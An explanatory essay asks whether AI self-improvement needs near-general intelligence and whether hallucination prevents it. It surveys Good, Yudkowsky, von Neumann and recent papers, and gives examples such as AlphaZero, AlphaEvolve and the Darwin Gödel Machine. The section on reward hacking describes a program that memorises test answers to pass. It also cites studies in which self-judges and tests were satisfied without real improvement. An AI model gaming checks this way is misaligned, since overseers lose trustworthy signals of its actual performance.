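# Does AI self-improvement require near-general intelligence, and does hallucination stand in the way?

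## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is any process in which a system's own outputs or actions improve the performance of that system or its successor. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that would design better machines. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it a practical matter because they can write code, grade answers and produce training data, which are all steps in building a language model. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba among the companies now investing heavily in systems of this kind.

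Sceptics often argue that an AI system must come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it can learn on its own and keep improving. An AGI is a system that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Sceptics usually cite hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. If a system cannot distinguish its true outputs from its false ones, it will train on its own mistakes.

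### The argument

Put in order, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Lasting self-improvement needs reliable judgement of one's own outputs.
2. Hallucination shows that present systems lack this judgement.
3. Only a nearly general system could have it.
4. Therefore self-improvement must wait for near-AGI.

The first and third premises are enough to make near-AGI a requirement for self-improvement. The second adds that today's systems fall short of it. If hallucination disappeared, the requirement would remain, but the main evidence that current systems don't meet it would be gone.

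No single author appears to have set out all three premises in one text; they circulate separately, and people join them in conversation. A recent example of the hallucination half is the Washington Examiner's *Self-improvement or self-deception?* (2026), an opinion piece by Jacqueline Cartier, a corporate and legislative strategist. Cartier worries that AI systems increasingly learn from one another and check one another's work. She argues that prediction does not separate what is true from what is merely plausible, so when models write code for later models, early guesses become assumptions that the later systems inherit. She calls this "self-reinforcement" rather than self-improvement. Her remedy is human oversight, and she does not say that AGI would cure the problem.

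Others raise the same worry about model collapse, in which successive models lose diversity and accuracy as they learn from earlier models' outputs. The blog post *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* (2026) treats both hallucination and collapse as signs that models will eventually break down without human supervision. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) presents collapse as the likely outcome of self-training, rather than the AGI that enthusiasts expect. *CARE* (2026), a technical paper on customer-service agents, states the first premise more cautiously, calling the reliability of self-generated feedback a central challenge because a generator and an evaluator with the same biases can reinforce each other's errors.

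The half of the claim about near-general intelligence has its own sources. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests AGI as one answer to what today's models are missing, since humans still set their goals and decide which changes count as progress. The article adds that the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) comes close to holding both halves of the claim. He guesses that the process would have to start at about human level, without ruling out a lower starting point, and warns that undetected errors could build up until a system misjudges its own successors. But he lists these as separate difficulties and does not derive one from the other.

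Perhaps the closest spoken version of the claim comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In Davos in January 2026, he was asked whether AI models could soon "close the loop" and improve themselves. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that "you may need AGI itself" for this in some domains, meaning messy ones where nobody can check an answer quickly. He could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics. The reason he gives is the difficulty of checking answers, which may or may not be related to hallucination.

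Zhang and colleagues make the most similar scholarly argument. They too argue that unreliable self-evaluation keeps current models below a threshold for sustained self-improvement. But the threshold they propose is introspection rather than AGI. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and direct changes at them.

### The parts of a self-improvement loop

In a simple self-improvement loop, a test script can do the judging. Suppose a model has to write a short program that finds the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers. It writes eight attempts, and the script runs each one on two lists. The correct result is 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, since 2.5 is halfway between the two middle values. Three attempts get both right. A training step then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour,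 to make it more likely to write programs like those three. The loop then repeats with another task.

The model that writes the attempts is the generator, the test script is the verifier, and the training step is the updater. In general, a generator produces candidates, which can be answers, data or code changes. A verifier scores them, and an updater changes the system according to the scores.

One model may fill more than one of these roles, but it does not have to. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement by autonomy, meaning that the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on the results of earlier ones. They state that "self" does not rule out outside components such as separate verifiers or teacher models. The median loop meets this definition, although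 the model does not decide which programs pass.

Verifiers vary a great deal. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of 114 studies, lists the signals that guide such loops: a unit test (a small automatic check of a piece of code, like the script above), an outcome in some environment, a reference answer, the system's own judgement, or the score of another model trained to judge. A test script is an external check, unlike asking the same model whether its program looks correct, because the script's result does not depend on the model's judgement. The first premise refers to judging "one's own outputs" but does not specify whether a system may use an external check to do so.

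### Four things called self-improvement

People use the word for at least four processes, and the argument does not bear on all of them equally.

The mildest form of self-improvement is revising an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill, notices that the shares do not add up, and tells it to check again. The second answer is right, but the model has not changed, so the next person to ask may get the same wrong split.

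Self-training goes further, because it updates a model's weights using the model's own outputs. The median loop is one case. A more familiar one would be a homework app whose model works through thousands of old exercises, checks its results against the answer key, and trains on the solutions it got right, so that pupils who open the app next term get a different model.

Continual learning is learning from experience after deployment, without a new training run. For example, a shop's online assistant might learn on Monday that the returns address has changed and give every customer the new one on Tuesday, without an engineer retraining it.

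Designing a successor comes last. For example, an engineer might ask a coding assistant to speed up the software that will train the assistant's next version. Richard Socher, the head of You.com, summed up the ambition behind his new start-up in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026): "AI is code, and AI can code." In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (May 2026), Hassabis said he was seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make human engineers more productive.

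Chen and colleagues make similar distinctions based on what a loop changes. A correction may affect only the current task. It may persist, in weights or in something simpler such as a stored prompt or a memory file. It may change the improver, their name for the procedure that proposes changes, or it may change the evaluator. They add that a lasting change is not necessarily an improvement, and that a system able to edit its own improver does not necessarily end up with a better one. The word "lasting" in the first premise excludes corrections that affect only the current task, like the one to the restaurant bill, but it could refer to any of the other three kinds.

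A second classification concerns how deep the improvement goes. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels:

- Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better. Computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection do this.
- Self-improvement, the weak form, tunes a system's performance while its basic algorithm stays much the same. Gains come quickly at first and then dwindle.
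- Recursive self-improvement, the strong form, makes the system better at improving itself, so that in theory the gains need not dwindle.

He illustrates the weak form with an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. In 2015 he knew of no working example of the strong form. Zhang and colleagues, writing in 2026, place almost all current language models and agents at the weak level and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong one.

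Distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement takes an experiment, because an unchanged procedure may produce a better final system simply by searching for longer. In the "swap test" that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers give the earlier and the later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what each produces. Only four of the 26 studies in their review that claimed a better improvement procedure made such a comparison. Self-improvement in any of the four senses can be weak or strong. For example, a model that helps to design its successor is engaged in weak self-improvement if the successor is only better at its tasks, and in strong self-improvement if the successor is also better at designing the model after it.

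### What counts as near-AGI

The argument's conclusion gives a date relative to AGI, and some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. The World Economic Forum's AGI council has a fairly permissive working definition. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council's work, describes it in the World Economic Forum transcript as a system that can perform tasks requiring human-like cognitive function across a range of digital settings. Hassabis sets a stricter standard in the same recording. His forecast is for a system with all human cognitive capabilities, and he counts working robotics as part of AGI. A model that could do any office job on a computer but could not control a robot might meet the council's definition but would not meet his.

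The disagreement extends to whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI had suggested its new model, Astra, might mark AGI's arrival or approach. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer the field, thinks a truly intelligent system should need far less training text and computing power than today's models.

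"Near-AGI" is ambiguous partly because, as Musser explains, generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. The term could therefore mean broad but mediocre ability, or excellence at nearly everything with a few persistent gaps, and no agreed scale measures how far either is from AGI. The near-AGI condition in the argument's conclusion was met years ago if Agüera y Arcas is right, but is still some way off if Bach is right.

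The argument holds that continual learning requires AGI or something close to it, but two sources reverse the order. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning and reliability among six problems that researchers must solve before AGI can exist. *Google DeepMind CEO*, a heise report on Hassabis's views, also counts continuous learning among the breakthroughs still needed for AGI. Both orders can be right only if continual learning and AGI arrive at about the same time.

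### Hallucination, ordinary error and reward hacking

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported but presented as true. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper on OpenAI's website, attributes hallucinations partly to false statements that a model cannot distinguish from facts during training. Suppose a model writes a program to compute a median. If it warns that the program may fail on lists of even length, and the program does, the model has made an ordinary error. If the program calls a built-in function that does not exist in the programming language, and the model describes that function with complete confidence, the model has hallucinated. The boundary is not sharp, because many ordinary mistakes also come without a warning.

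The difference matters for a verifier that reads only the model's description of its work, because the description contains a sign of the error only in the first case. A test script will reject both programs, because neither gives the right results.

Reward hacking is a different fault from hallucination. It means raising the score a system is trained on without doing what the score was meant to measure. Suppose one of the eight programs does no sorting and simply returns 2 for the first test list and 2.5 for the second. It passes because two memorised answers are enough to satisfy the test, and the updater will make programs like it more common. A model that never hallucinated could still write such a program, since nothing in it need be false or invented. Cartier's article in the Washington Examiner calls this problem "specification gaming" and discusses it alongside hallucination as if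 the two were the same.

Studies of real self-improvement loops show both kinds of gap between scores and real improvement. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy, measured against hidden answers, did not change. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

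Model collapse is a different problem from hallucination, although popular accounts tend to confuse the two. It concerns the whole range of a model's outputs over several generations of training, not the truth of any one statement. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an independent obstacle that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

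## Arguments that general intelligence must come first

Long before chatbot hallucination was a concern, several authors argued that a machine must reach some minimum level before it can improve itself, but they disagree about what that minimum is. Good set it at superiority to human intellect, and the mathematician John von Neumann set it at a certain complexity. More recent authors define it by a system's knowledge of its own workings or its control over its own learning. The argument's third premise, that only a nearly general system could judge itself reliably, requires the minimum to be general intelligence or something close to it.

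### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

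Good's argument gives a sufficient condition for runaway improvement, which is that an explosion follows if a machine is ultraintelligent. People who cite him to show that general intelligence is required need the converse, that no explosion can happen without such a machine, and his argument does not establish this. It depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, so a machine that outdid every engineer at that but could not write a decent poem would start the same process. The sceptics make an even stronger claim, that without general intelligence there can be no lasting improvement at all, runaway or otherwise. Yet the loop that trains a model to write better median programs produces lasting improvement, even though nobody expects it to lead to an explosion.

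The intelligence explosion that Good called unquestionable also requires that the gains from successive redesigns don't shrink too quickly. Otherwise, each machine could be better than the last while the total improvement stayed limited. If one redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their sum never passes 20.

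Good also expected machines to learn long before any explosion. His machine would contain an artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. It would become ultraintelligent by learning from experience. Until then, he thought, people and machines working closely together would probably do the best intellectual work.

In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) set a lower and vaguer threshold. The explosion would begin with a machine "good enough" to design an even better one. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size". This is perhaps his closest statement to the modern claim about near-AGI, but it was a guess about usefulness, and decades of useful narrow software, from spam filters to route planners, count against it.

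The same lecture defines learning without mentioning generality. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it changes the procedure based on experience and the changes tend to be improvements. Good called it learning of type II when the organisation also improves its method of changing the procedure, which is close to what people now call recursive self-improvement.

Good then asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved, which is the problem behind the sceptics' first premise. He answered that a machine that sorts data points into clusters could use a formula to measure how well a sorting separates the clusters, and reward itself for a better one without any outside response. He found no such easy criterion for more general kinds of input, where the machine would need some measure of how simple a hypothesis is. If he was right, reliable self-judgement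 is easier for a narrow system than for a broad one, which counts against the third premise.

### Seed AI and the mouse problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a system that would be the starting point of recursive self-improvement. In the chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the seed AI approach becomes useful only once some intelligence is present, and that recursive self-improvement comes later still. A program with full access to its own code gains little from that access if it cannot tell a good change from a bad one. But "some intelligence" is much less than AGI. Yudkowsky also said in a 2006 message to a mailing list that he had written the chapter in 2002 and had changed many of his opinions since.

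Some later definitions of seed AI include generality. The Alignment Forum's entry, for example, describes seed AI as an AGI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human intervention. This makes every seed AI general by definition, but it is not evidence that a narrower program could not usefully rewrite itself.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called Good's condition sufficient "but far more than necessary". His main example is natural selection, which produced human intelligence through mutation, recombination and selection, without foresight. The size of the search made up for this, covering between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms by one rough estimate. Human engineers consider far fewer designs but choose them much more intelligently.

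An AI could fall somewhere between evolution and a computer scientist. It might make cruder changes than a computer scientist would, but many more of them, and it could use each improvement to help find the next. Evolution, by contrast, did not use *Homo erectus*'s intelligence to choose later mutations.

Yudkowsky also sets out a case for a threshold, which is probably the best one available to the sceptics. Mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI not yet competent at computer science might likewise contribute almost nothing to its own redesign. Human researchers would have to do the work until the AI could compete with them. He regards this as a real possibility rather than an established fact.

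As an upper limit on the ability needed to start an intelligence explosion, he imagines the AI equivalent of von Neumann, working on computer science faster and in more parallel lines than any previous designers. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His own median estimate is well above an improved compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) and significantly below the von Neumann AI. He admits that the estimate rests mostly on ignorance.

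Yudkowsky's mice lack skill in designing minds. For an AI, that skill is computer science, which is demanding but is only one profession. As he notes, a system could be very good at it without being very good at manipulating people, for example. The mouse argument also applies only to redesign. A mouse can learn a maze without understanding neurons, because its brain changes in response to success and failure. Self-training works the same way when a separate program updates the AI.

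### Von Neumann's critical size

In the late 1940s, von Neumann noticed that machines generally make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms have offspring as complex as they are and sometimes evolve into more complex forms. He concluded that there must be a threshold, a "critical size", below which an automaton (a self-operating machine) can build only simpler automata and above which it can build others as complex as itself or more so.

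His solution, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, was a machine with a blueprint of itself. Its constructor can build any machine from a blueprint, its copier duplicates blueprints, and its controller directs both. The controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprint of the whole machine. It then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy and attaches the other copy to it, so that the offspring can also reproduce. The design also allows for evolution, because if an accident changes the part of the blueprint that describes some extra component, the offspring inherit the change.

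None of this requires general intelligence. Von Neumann never precisely defined complexity, which he described as the "potentiality to do things." The machine that crosses his threshold only has to copy a blueprint and follow it. Bacteria reproduce and evolve without understanding biology, and programmers can write a quine, a program that prints its own source code, in a single line. A machine that can build equally complex machines also has no particular tendency to build better ones. In von Neumann's scheme, improvements come from accidental changes, and differences in survival select among those changes.

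### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues carry von Neumann's idea over to AI by replacing reproduction with introspection. Their construction has four steps.

1. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result about what programs can compute. Take any procedure *f* that accepts the text of a program and always returns the text of some program. The theorem says that there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. For example, let *f* turn any text into a program that prints that text. Then *e* is a program that prints *e*, which is a quine.
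2. They choose a different procedure, which turns any program into one that simulates it for at most *T* steps. The theorem now yields a program that simulates its own operation. The limit of *T* steps is necessary because some programs never finish, and the theorem covers only procedures that always return a result.
3. They add an evaluator *V*, which scores the simulated run, and a modifier *M*, which rewrites the program in the light of the score. The whole chain still takes in a program and returns a program, so the theorem applies again. It yields a program that simulates itself, scores what it sees and outputs a modified version.
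4. They let the modified version run next and do the same, which gives a sequence of programs, each written by the one before.

They then conjecture that only a system whose first self-improving program has this structure can sustain recursive self-modification. They prove a related result for a program that can make any edit to any part of itself and keep that ability afterwards. If such a program computes its own edits and nobody supplies its code from outside, it must contain a complete description of itself and the machinery to read it.

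The proof considers the case where a program makes no changes to itself. To produce an identical successor, the program has to write out its entire text, so it must have a complete description of that text. This step seems to assume that a program writes out each successor in full. A text editor, by contrast, can change one line of a file in place without reproducing the others.

A larger difficulty is that real AI systems rarely work without outside help. A company can give a coding agent the files that contain its own code. Zhang and colleagues accept that such an agent does not need a built-in self-description, but they do not consider its self-modification autonomous. This standard is stricter than that of Yang and colleagues, who allow outside verifiers and teacher models. The result therefore applies to fully independent self-improvement, which excludes most of the self-improvement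 that people argue about.

#### The Gödel machine

Zhang and colleagues also connect their program to the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine contains a problem solver and a program that searches for mathematical proofs. It may rewrite any of its own software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one. The proof starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, environment and rewards. If the axioms are consistent and the goal can be stated formally, every change the machine makes is the best available choice, judged by that goal.

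Zhang and colleagues show that if they replace their evaluator with a proof checker and their modifier with a proof searcher, the resulting program makes the same sequence of changes to itself as a Gödel machine. The design doesn't require a general goal, since a designer could reward the machine for playing a single board game well. The obstacle is proving that a change to complicated software will be useful. Zhang and colleagues note that working systems rely on statistical tests and benchmarks instead of such proofs.

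Another of their theorems shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for answering such questions about what programs do. The limit applies to an AGI as much as to a chess engine, since both are programs, so it doesn't support the sceptics' case. In practice, a program can be judged by what it does within a limited time, as a test script does, and narrow systems can do this too.

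#### What the theorem leaves open

Kleene's theorem proves that a self-simulating program exists, but not that any particular language model contains one. Zhang and colleagues therefore call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition" within their formal setting. They think current models fall short, but say this is an assessment of how those models are built and does not follow from the theorem alone. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance, which would still depend on the evaluator and the modifier.

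Their main argument against current models is that there is no established evidence that a deployed language model can read or control its own weights, which are far larger than the amount of text it can take in at once. They add that a single pass through a standard model allows only a limited depth of computation, and that a model's remarks about itself may repeat how people and earlier AI systems write about uncertainty. On their account, an agent that rewrites the software around a model but leaves the model unchanged has only partial control over itself.

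Introspection in this sense differs from generality. A chess program could have it if it held its own source code, simulated itself and scored its games. It would need a simulator that can run any program, but an ordinary laptop can do that. People have general intelligence but cannot read or rewrite their own neurons. An AI could therefore match people at every cognitive task and still fall below the introspection threshold.

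### Managing one's own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) propose a less mathematical requirement in the position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, and here it means managing one's own learning. They divide it into knowing one's abilities, tasks and learning strategies; planning what to learn and how; and evaluating whether the learning is working. For example, a runner who takes up football does all three when she notices that her stamina is good but her ball control is poor, plans drills to match, and finds a coach when she stops improving.

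In most self-improving AI systems, people make these decisions in advance. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition and give two reasons why it limits improvement. A procedure that suits one domain may fail in another. Training on worked solutions with correct answers can improve a model's reasoning, for example, but it won't teach a robot fine motor skills. A fixed procedure can also become unsuitable as the system becomes more capable, just as simple corrections help a beginner more than they help an advanced player.

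Liu and van der Schaar illustrate the difference with existing systems. STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning, leaves nearly all the management of learning to its designers. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next. It outperformed versions with externally set goals, including one that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But its method of acquiring new skills never changes, and Liu and van der Schaar suggest this may hold it back on harder problems.

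The Voyager result is evidence that a system can sometimes choose its own lessons better than people can. But it comes from a single game, and both STaR and Voyager improved themselves while people still controlled important parts of the process. Liu and van der Schaar do not deny this, and their claim is about improvement that is both sustained and general. A system that keeps learning across many domains will plausibly need to manage its own learning across them. The argument is weaker for a system that stays in one domain, because its designers can fit the learning procedure to that domain.

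They do not recommend waiting for AGI either. They argue that today's language-model agents already have many ingredients of intrinsic metacognition, and they favour dividing the work of managing an agent's learning between the agent and people.

### Improvement without a general agent

In all the arguments so far, a single system works on itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler rejects that model in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He points out that people develop AI through many separate tasks, such as collecting data, proposing network designs, writing training code and testing the results. Each task has a definite product, and a specialised system can do it or help with it. As such systems take over more tasks, AI research speeds up and produces better systems, which can take over still more.

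This is a feedback loop that runs through the whole research process, so no single program has to rewrite itself or understand all of it. Computer hardware has developed in much the same way for decades. Engineers use computers to design chips, the chips go into faster computers, and engineers use those to design the next chips. The design software does not need general intelligence for this to work.

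Drexler accepts that AI could become able to do almost anything. He expects this general ability to come from a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones when someone needs them. In his account, the collection as a whole becomes more general as it improves, so no single agent needs general ability beforehand.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes an extreme version of a similar world, in which many AI projects trade code and algorithms, and each machine improves mostly through the wider economy or published research rather than by modifying itself. No single part of that economy can get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought a single leading system was more likely, because he expected an AI to get very large returns from investing in its own intelligence. But he conceded that chess programs had progressed faster once their developers shared improvements openly,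 and this made him take the distributed scenario more seriously.

The main difficulty for Drexler's account is coordination. Someone has to decide which services to build, combine their outputs and notice when the effort is going wrong. If people do this, the loop is not fully autonomous, and an AI that did it might need to be fairly general. Drexler treats planning as another service that can offer competing proposals for people to choose from. This answers the objection that AI needs a general agent to improve, but leaves open whether it can improve without people.

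The history of AI since 2019 also fits his picture only partly. A single language model now translates, summarises and writes code, which once required separate programs, so one broad system can be more practical than many narrow ones. But this does not prove that narrow systems cannot improve each other, so self-improvement may still not require generality.

Whether Drexler's process counts as *self*-improvement depends on what one includes in the system. The research operation as a whole improves itself, because its outputs make it better at producing the next ones, though the testing software within it does not improve itself when it helps produce a better model.

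### Whether continual learning or AGI comes first

Hassabis counts continual learning among the breakthroughs that AGI still needs. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also treat it as a missing step towards AGI. All three therefore place continual learning before AGI, which reverses the sceptics' order.

If continual learning were the last capability needed for AGI, a loose version of the sceptics' claim would still hold, since continual learning would have arrived only when AGI was near. But AGI would have depended on continual learning, rather than the reverse.

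Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose someone defines AGI as a system that can use language, reason and learn continually, each as well as a person can. A system that excels at the first two but cannot learn after deployment is then not an AGI, and it becomes one when its engineers add continual learning. No such system would have learned continually before AGI arrived, but only because continual learning is part of the definition.

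Whether AGI requires continual learning depends on the definition. If AGI must match people at *all* cognitive tasks, it presumably has to learn a new job over several months, as people do, but it might not if it only has to match them at *most* tasks. Hassabis's standard, which includes all human cognitive capabilities, seems to require continual learning, while a standard based on performing a wide range of digital tasks may not.

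Defining AGI to include continual learning does not show that continual learning requires AGI, though people can easily infer one from the other. A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk learns continually, but it can only filter spam. Large neural networks are harder to update this way because new training can erase old abilities. That problem comes from how they store what they learn, and a definition of AGI cannot settle it.

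## Narrow systems that have improved themselves

A spam filter that learns from its users is a modest counterexample to the idea that lasting self-improvement requires general intelligence. There are stronger ones. In 2017, two DeepMind programs taught themselves to play board games at a superhuman level, given only the rules. More recently, engineers have used language models in iterative systems that speed up AI training or rewrite their own software, even though the models hallucinate.

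### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by imitating the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

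AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one possible line of play. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into its rating of every move on the way there. The moves that the search tries most often are usually much stronger than the moves to which the network gives the highest probability.

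The network then learns from the search. Suppose it gives a move a probability of 10%, but the move receives 800 of the 1,600 visits because it keeps leading to good positions. Training pushes the network's probability towards 50%, so that next time it recommends the move without a search. The next search starts from better recommendations and can find even better moves.

At the end of each game, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce the quantity

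*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *v* is the network's prediction of the result, *p* its move probabilities and *π* the probabilities from the search. The term (*z* − *v*)² is large when the network predicted the wrong winner, and −*π* · log *p* is large when it assigned low probabilities to moves that the search rated highly. The term *c*‖*θ*‖² penalizes large network weights.

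The generator in this loop is the network together with its search, the verifier is the code that applies the rules of Go, and the updater is the training step. The program also uses its own evaluations of positions to guide the search and to resign when a position looks hopeless. But game results keep correcting these evaluations, so they can become good even if they start out useless.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A second AlphaGo Zero with a larger network played 29 million games over 40 days. It then beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11.

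AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on its search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the larger version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Human examples mattered less. Silver and colleagues trained a similar network to predict expert moves, and it predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

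AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report these results from 100-game matches:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
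| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on years of human tuning. The short training times somewhat understate the computation involved, since 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once.

AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network with a new one only if the new one won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. It still improved, so checking each new version was unnecessary as long as the game results were reliable.

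AlphaZero is probably the clearest counterexample to the claim that self-improvement requires near-general intelligence. It has no language and no knowledge beyond a single game, and DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game.

### AlphaEvolve

Most useful tasks don't have a winner, but a program can score many of them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, relies on such scoring programs to improve computer code. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

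1. It takes a program from a database, along with some other good programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program is promising, it goes into the database.

The generator is a pair of language models, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. The verifier is the evaluation function. The database acts as the updater by changing the examples given to the models next, while their weights stay the same. It keeps a variety of good programs instead of only the best one, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on a single idea.

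#### Gains in Google's own computing

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to decide which machines in Google's data centres should run which jobs. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), states that the formula had been in use for more than a year.

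AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Training involves multiplying enormous matrices (grids of numbers), which the hardware has to split into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the block sizes, which made one important routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The work took days, while engineers would have needed months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to the announcement.

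This feedback loop is real but weak. The change reduced Gemini's training time without making it any better at proposing code. Ten successive savings of 1% would reduce training time by less than 10%, and there is no guarantee of finding ten. Google could use the savings to train a better model, but its staff would have to decide to do that.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a key part of a widely used type of AI model by 32% and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Other design tools later found the same bits independently, so the circuit result is weaker evidence than it seems.

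In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

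These are the company's own accounts, but the method has some outside support. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which mostly improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. It is a coding agent made up of a language model and scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent edits the scaffolding but not the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named it after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it uses tests instead of proofs to judge whether a change is an improvement.

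The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The generator is the agent, the verifier is the set of coding tests, and the updater is the procedure that maintains the archive and picks parents.

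#### Results and cost

After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose more, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of the extra gain is probably luck, because choosing the best of many agents on a small test favours agents that happen to suit it.

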